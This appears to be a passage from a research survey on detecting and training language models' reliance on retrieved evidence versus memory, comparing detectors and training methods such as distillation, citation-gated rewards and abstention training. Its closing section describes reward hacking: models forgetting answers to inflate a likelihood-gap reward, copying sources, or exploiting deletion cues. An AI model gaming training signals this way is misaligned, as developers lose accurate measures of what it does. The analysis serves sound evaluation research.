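The table shows AUROCs for finding unsupported sentences. The likelihood gap and the judge both used models with 14 billion parameters. AlignScore and MiniCheck are smaller models trained to check facts against a text.

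| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Likelihood gap for the sentence | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment checker | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

The judge did best on every benchmark. The likelihood gap performed about as well as ContextCite and the entailment checker on the first two, but it was the worst of all the measures on RAGBench. According to Bouke, this is because models can answer many of the RAGBench questions from memory, so even a supported sentence has a small gap. Another possible cause is that he had to cut off part of the text in 23.4% of the RAGBench cases.

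Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence the whole answer's score, raising the AUROC by 0.057 on RAGTruth, 0.033 on TofuEval and 0.071 on RAGBench. An average can obscure an unsupported sentence. If three equally long sentences have gaps of 1.2, 0.9 and 0 per token, the answer averages 0.7, the same as if every sentence had a gap of 0.7. To find answers with at least one unsupported sentence, Bouke used the lowest sentence gap instead of the average, which raised the AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.736 to 0.814.

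The gap's main advantages are that it takes little computing and needs no specially trained checker. The next table gives Bouke's estimates of the computing needed for RAGTruth, in billions of arithmetic operations per sentence.

| Method | AUROC | Operations per sentence (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 0.717 | 429 |
| MiniCheck, reading all the evidence | 0.831 | 717 |
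| Gap combined with leave-one-out and other scores, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 0.773 | 17,897 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 20,376 |

The smallest scorer used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing, but the AUROC of 0.745 came from the 14-billion-parameter scorer, which we estimate needs about 4,000 billion operations, or a fifth of the judge's total. Where MiniCheck suits the material, it is a better choice than either version, because it was much more accurate than the small scorer and used less than twice the computing.

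Leave-one-out scores were more useful for showing a reader which evidence to check. Bouke split the evidence into five chunks and, for each sentence, picked the chunk whose removal lowered the sentence's likelihood most. Three annotators examined 120 supported sentences and judged that the chosen chunk fully or partly supported 82.5% of them.

### Why the rankings change

Entailment checkers are moderately good at detecting unsupported sentences but near chance at identifying where an answer came from. This is expected, since their only inputs are the passage and the answer.

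The Jensen–Shannon divergence shows the opposite pattern. It tied for first on provenance when measured at the disputed number. Bouke averaged it over sentences to detect unsupported text, and his two versions scored 0.65 and 0.61 on RAGTruth. Perplexity, which doesn't compare runs, scored 0.66.

One likely reason is that the divergence does not depend on which answer the model gave. Suppose the passage gives 1931, and the model with no memory of the footbridge is about to write the year. The divergence between its predictions with and without the passage is 0.86 bits, whether the model then writes 1931 or, wrongly, 1947. The likelihood gap, however, is 3.89 for 1931 and −3.00 for 1947 if the passage lowers the probability of 1947 from 0.02 to 0.001.

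For provenance, ignoring the answer matters less, because a small divergence at the number suggests that the model could have written it without the evidence. Averaging over a sentence also includes many words whose predictions change for reasons of style or topic. The two studies differ in both the labels and the averaging, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes. A fair test would compute the divergence at the disputed number and over the whole sentence, then compare each result with both kinds of label.

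A measure of how far predictions move can still help detect unsupported text when combined with other information. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) compares a model's predictions given the retrieved documents with its predictions given random ones. Its distance measure treats a switch between words of similar meaning as a small change. The paper combines this measure with a score for how late in the model's layers the final prediction emerges, and takes late emergence as a sign that the model is drawing on internal knowledge. On RAGTruth, the combination had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 across four models. These figures are for whole answers, so they aren't comparable with Bouke's figures for sentences.

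### When is it worth flagging an answer?

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a user has to decide which ones to flag. That decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on precision, the share of flags that are correct.

Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed answer from memory cost c. A correct flag saves c, and a wrong one costs 1. If the precision is p, the average gain per flag is:

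p × c − (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − 1

Flagging is therefore worthwhile only if precision exceeds 1/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, and 0.17 if it is five times as bad. The earlier detector, which raised 23 flags of which 4 were right, is worth using only if a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false flag.

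Abbas and colleagues found that the highest precision on any model was 0.45, so flagging was never worthwhile when a miss and a false flag were equally harmful. At that precision, it becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false flag. Many users would probably consider a miss at least that much worse, since a false flag only makes someone check a sound citation, while a miss leaves the reader with a false account of where the answer came from.

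Flagging worked best for Qwen2.5-14B. It reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% when a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, and by 46% when a miss counted five times as much. For the other five models, flagging had little or no effect at the threefold weighting.

When misses carry a high penalty, flagging everything also becomes reasonable, so a detector has to beat that policy too. About one in five of the 14B model's answers in this test came from memory. If a miss counts for five units and a false flag for one, the penalty for 100 answers would be 100 units with no flags and 80 with every answer flagged. The detector flagged 35 and reduced the penalty to 54, which we calculate would require 13 or 14 correct flags. The proportion from memory was one in five because the test left out answers that repeated the edited number while objecting to it. If answers from memory were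 rarer, the same ranking would give lower precision.

### How far do the results extend?

The main limit is the size of the models. Abbas and colleagues tested open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the scorers and judge in Bouke's comparison were no larger. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and their providers generally hide the probabilities needed to compute these scores.

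Results may be worse for larger models. Within the Qwen family, the AUROC of the entropy score fell with each increase in model size, from 0.877 for the smallest model to 0.743 for the largest. The 0.877 figure is based on only six answers from memory, but the AUROC also declined across the other four models. Larger models have also memorized more facts, and the score was weaker for facts that a model had already memorized.

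The provenance comparison is also narrow, covering only answers with a number that appears in the passages. The researchers reimplemented every rival method except ContextCite. Many of the answers in the support benchmarks came from models released in 2023, and newer models make different mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

### Matching the measure to the question

The table lists the most suitable measure for each question a user might ask, given these results and the earlier experiments.

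| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support this answer? | A trained fact-checker or a language model as judge, with all the evidence | Neither shows where the answer came from |
| Which sentences should a reviewer check first, if no trained checker is available? | The likelihood gap for each sentence | Supported sentences score low if the scorer already knew the facts |
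| Could the model have answered without the evidence? | A run with the question alone | Being able to answer from memory doesn't mean that the model did |
| Does the answer depend on a particular fact? | Counterfactual substitution in every copy of the fact, including titles | The edit creates a conflict if the model remembers the original |
| Will the model accept a corrected record? | Counterfactual substitution with a small, plausible change | The result depends on the prompt and the size of the change |
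| How often does the model answer from memory when the evidence disagrees? | Counterfactual substitution on a sample of questions | The rate may differ when memory and evidence agree |
| Which passage affected the answer most? | Leave-one-out or ContextCite, with copies of a fact grouped together | A low score may mean that the model already knew the fact |
| Did this answer come from memory, although the evidence agrees with it? | No measure has passed an independent test; the change in entropy at the key word is a weak clue | It mainly detects what the model knew |
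| Can the model itself report which source it used? | Asking it directly, as a clue only | Nobody has shown that its reports are reliable when both sources agree |

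## What happens when models are trained on evidence use?

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model more accurate but less dependent on its evidence. Developers can also train for evidence use directly, for example by teaching a model to abstain when a passage is missing. The model's scores on removal tests then rise sharply but are harder to interpret, because it may have learned when to abstain without learning to take its answers from the passage.

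### Better answers, weaker control by the evidence

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the main experiment, the student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 30 billion.

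The questions were about scientific papers. For each test question, the researchers changed the fact that determined the answer, along with every mention that depended on it, and checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. They called it "bypass" when the model kept its original answer after the edit, and measured it among the questions the model had first answered correctly. They also tested reworded evidence and deleted evidence.

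| Outcome | Before training (%) | After ordinary distillation (%) | After distillation on paired documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original document | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct with reworded evidence | 48.7 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Correct with the edited document | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Bypass | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Abstained when the evidence was deleted | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |

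Ordinary distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on the original documents and lowered it by 5.3 points on the edited ones, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 5.1–12.4). On a second dataset, accuracy likewise rose by 2.1 points on the original documents and fell by 2.6 on the edited ones. Bypass covers a different set of questions for each model, but that doesn't explain its increase, because it also rose as a share of all questions, from 9.8% to 18.8%.

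Memory probably explains much of it. Before training, the researchers measured how strongly the student favoured each original answer when given no document. Bypass later rose by 5 points in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest.

Xu and colleagues also prove that ordinary training data can't teach a model the difference between reading an answer in a passage and remembering it. If the footbridge question always comes with a passage that gives 1931, a model that has memorized "1931" does just as well as one that reads the passage. If the training data also contains the question with a passage that gives 1958, a model that ignores the passage can be right at most half the time.

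Their remedy trains the student on both documents and adds a penalty when the supported answer doesn't lead by enough. For the passage that gives 1931, the penalty is:

max(0, m − s(1931) + s(1958))

Here s is the answer's average log-probability per token with that passage in the input, and m is the required lead, set at 0.20. If s is −0.10 for 1931 and −0.25 for 1958, the lead is 0.15, which is 0.05 short of m, so the penalty is 0.05. With the other passage in the input, 1958 must lead 1931 by the same margin. Training with this penalty recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited documents, but bypass was still higher than before any training.

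Accuracy and dependence on the evidence can also improve together. When the researchers showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact text that contained the answer, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. This method requires someone to mark the evidence for every training question.

### Rewarding answers that their citations support

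*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found a similar problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model searches medical sources, summarises the evidence with citations and then answers. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with citations that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

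They then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if every claim passed a check against its own citations:

reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + smaller terms for the quality and number of searches

"Correct" and "gate" are each 0 or 1. An entailment checker calculates the support score, and the gate is 0 if any claim scores below the threshold. The model trained with this reward was 75.1% accurate, and 4.7% of its claims lacked support.

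The improvement in citations concerns whether the sources support the answer, which is almost the same property that the training rewarded. To test whether the answer depends on the sources, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Accuracy with normal results (%) | With irrelevant results (%) | With no results (%) |
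|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Then rewarded for correct, supported answers | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

Irrelevant results lowered accuracy by 5.2 points after training on correct answers alone and by 16.6 points after training that also rewarded support. These drops are approximate because the accuracies with normal results seem to come from the full benchmarks, not from the 800-question test the paper describes. Those accuracies match the full-benchmark averages, and no whole number of correct answers out of 800 would produce them. The 10.9-point gap between the two models with irrelevant results doesn't depend on them.

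That gap is good evidence that the second model depended more on what it retrieved. It doesn't show what the model did when the results were useless. The prompt told it to point out insufficient evidence, and Chen and colleagues don't count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Training with the evidence removed

Deng and colleagues turned their removal test for fact-checking into a training method called REAL. Each training claim appears once with all its sentences and once with the evidence deleted. In the first case, the model should give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. In the second, it should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The loss, which training reduces, is:

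loss = −log P(correct verdict and citations | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information", no citations | claim, remaining sentences)

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the evidence, and gives abstaining a probability of 0.2 without it, the two loss terms are 0.11 and 1.61, so training mostly pushes the model to abstain when the evidence is missing. If some evidence were left in by mistake, the model would learn to ignore evidence, so the researchers had three other models look for relevant sentences that the annotators had missed.

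The table compares REAL with ordinary fine-tuning of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both versions were trained only on FEVER. Immediate Sensitivity is the percentage of its accuracy that the model loses when the program deletes the sentences the model cited.

| Claims | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, REAL (%) | Immediate Sensitivity, ordinary | Immediate Sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
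| FEVER | 96.2 | 95.7 | 10.8 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 90.0 | 89.4 | 9.8 | 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5 | 74.9 | 3.9 | 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 87.9 | 88.9 | 9.2 | 92.6 |

On FEVER, two models with nearly the same accuracy behaved in opposite ways without the evidence. Deng and colleagues say that the gain in dependence did not reduce accuracy. That is true relative to the untrained model, but on Climate-FEVER, REAL was almost 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, so a model trained to notice missing evidence may abstain too often. The paper doesn't report how many of the extra errors were abstentions.

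Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered Immediate Sensitivity on FEVER, from the untrained model's 43.8 to 10.8. Part of this fall may have occurred because the model stopped giving the verdict "not enough information", rather than because it relied more on memory. The researchers had excluded claims with that label, so the ordinary training data contained no examples of abstaining. After four rounds of deletion, the model still got 85.6% of the claims right. Guessing between two equally common verdicts would give about 50%, so memory, leftover evidence or clues in the claims' wording probably helped too.

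### Did the model learn to use evidence or to abstain?

REAL's high scores are ambiguous for the same reason. The model may base its verdict on the evidence, or it may check that a relevant sentence is present and then answer from memory. It may also have learned to spot signs of deletion, such as a gap in the sentence numbers if the program kept the original numbering. *GRACE* (2026), which trains models to answer or abstain, warns that models learn superficial patterns if the examples with insufficient evidence are too easy to recognise.

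Suppose three models remember that the footbridge opened in 1931. They would behave identically when the key sentence is missing, but differently when the evidence is changed in other ways.

| Change to the passage | Takes the year from the passage | Checks for a relevant sentence, then uses memory | Uses memory unless it sees signs of a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the year deleted | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
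| Year changed to 1958 | 1958 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Sentence about the ironwork deleted | 1931 | 1931 | Abstains |

Rewording the key sentence would detect a fourth model, which recognises evidence by its phrasing and abstains when the phrasing changes. The three training studies ran different subsets of these tests.

| Test after training | REAL | Distillation on paired documents | MedAgent-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
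| Edited facts | No | Yes | No |
| Reworded evidence | No | Yes | No |
| A kind of removal not used in training | No | Yes, deletion | Yes, irrelevant or empty search results |

REAL's results on the other three datasets show that the model learned to abstain when its cited sentences are removed, and that this behaviour carries over to new subjects. But the program removed evidence in the same way each time, so the results don't establish that the model would change its verdict if the cited sentences were rewritten to support a different one.

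The paired distillation study provides better evidence of use. Its student was trained on edited facts, never on deletions, yet it abstained 19.1% of the time after deletion, compared with 14.4% after ordinary distillation. The improvement is modest, since the untrained student abstained 22.0% of the time.

A test with edited facts should measure how often the model gives the correct new answer, as well as how often it repeats the old one. When Xu and colleagues trained on the paired documents without the penalty, bypass fell from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited documents also fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%. The student repeated fewer of its old answers without getting more of the new ones right.

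Some kinds of missing evidence are much harder for models to notice than others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the refusal rate was 95.0% with random passages but only 74–77% with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. MedAgent-R1's irrelevant search results are more like the random passages, which are the easier case. *CLADE* (2026) tested pages that gave only a broader category than the question asked for, much as a passage might date the footbridge only to "the 1930s". Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page omitted the fact altogether, but on 55.3% when it gave the broader category.

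The AI company Aleph Alpha has tested a trained model on documents where the information really was missing. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* describes the company's method, which hides the sentences a model relies on most and trains it to abstain. The company then asked the model 100 questions about the legal files for a hydrogen pipeline, a task it had not trained on. The files didn't settle 22 of the questions, and the model recognised 20 of these, compared with 11 for a version without the training.

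The specially trained model probably abstained too often on questions that the files settled. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system in the comparison and gave 15 wrong verdicts, so no system was right on more than 85 of the 100 questions. The specially trained model gave only 5 wrong verdicts, so it must have abstained on at least 10 of the 78 questions that the files settled.

Aleph Alpha also reports a "grounding score", calculated from how often the model answers correctly with helpful evidence and abstains without it. If ε is the combined error rate, the score is:

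1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

An error rate of 5% gives a score of 0.71. Parcalabescu overstates what the score shows by describing it as the share of the answer that provably came from the document. A model that checks the document for a relevant sentence and then answers from memory could score a perfect 1, even though the document determined only whether it answered, not which answer it gave.

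### Training on the measure

When a model is trained to score well on a measure, it can raise its score in ways the measure's designers didn't intend. Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem when their citation reward made citations longer, and models can exploit other rewards in different ways.

The likelihood gap rises if an answer becomes less probable without the evidence. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains models to reason about three-dimensional scenes, rewards evidence by how much more probable it makes the correct answer, compared with a placeholder. If these probabilities come from the model being trained, it can raise its score by forgetting the answer. The footbridge model that remembers the year could raise its gap from 0.03 to 3.89 by forgetting the year, without answering any better when it has the passage.

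Training can widen the gap between a model's predictions with and without evidence even when it doesn't reward that gap, partly by making the predictions without evidence worse. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) used ordinary next-token prediction to train models from scratch on text with added search results. These models followed edited evidence more often than conventional ones but answered fewer questions correctly without evidence. One variant used summaries containing the missing facts instead of search results. The paper's perplexity figures imply an average gap per token of 0.70 for this variant and 0.07 for the standard one. About two-fifths of the difference came from worse predictions without the added text. The variant also answered fewer single-fact questions correctly when it had to use real search results (9.7% compared with 12.2%).

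*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models exploit faithfulness rewards by copying their sources, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. Chen and colleagues checked for copying in MedAgent-R1 and found only a small increase in word overlap with the evidence, from 0.31 before reinforcement learning to 0.34 after. When they doubled the weight on the support reward, however, the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about one point.

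Removal tests reward abstaining, which can be easier to learn than answering. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) counters this by adding irrelevant passages to evidence that is still sufficient, so the model also practises answering from cluttered inputs. *Search-G1* (2026) gives credit for sensitivity to deleted evidence only on questions where the model needed to search. This removes the incentive to abstain on facts the model already knows, which would make it look more dependent on the evidence than it is.

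Testing a trained model with a different evaluator is a weaker safeguard. *EvidenceRL* (2026) added a reward for agreement with the evidence, which raised one medical model's grounding score from 0.564 to 0.770 and lowered its diagnostic score from 0.575 to 0.545. Scores from a second evaluator changed in the same directions, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit flaws in the first. But if both evaluators only check whether the evidence supports an answer, both can miss that the answer came from memory.

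A safer check is to hold a different kind of test out of training and track its score alongside the training score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the reward used in training and the outcome developers want. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero is a warning. For a model trained on deletions, as in REAL, the held-out test could measure accuracy on edited facts.
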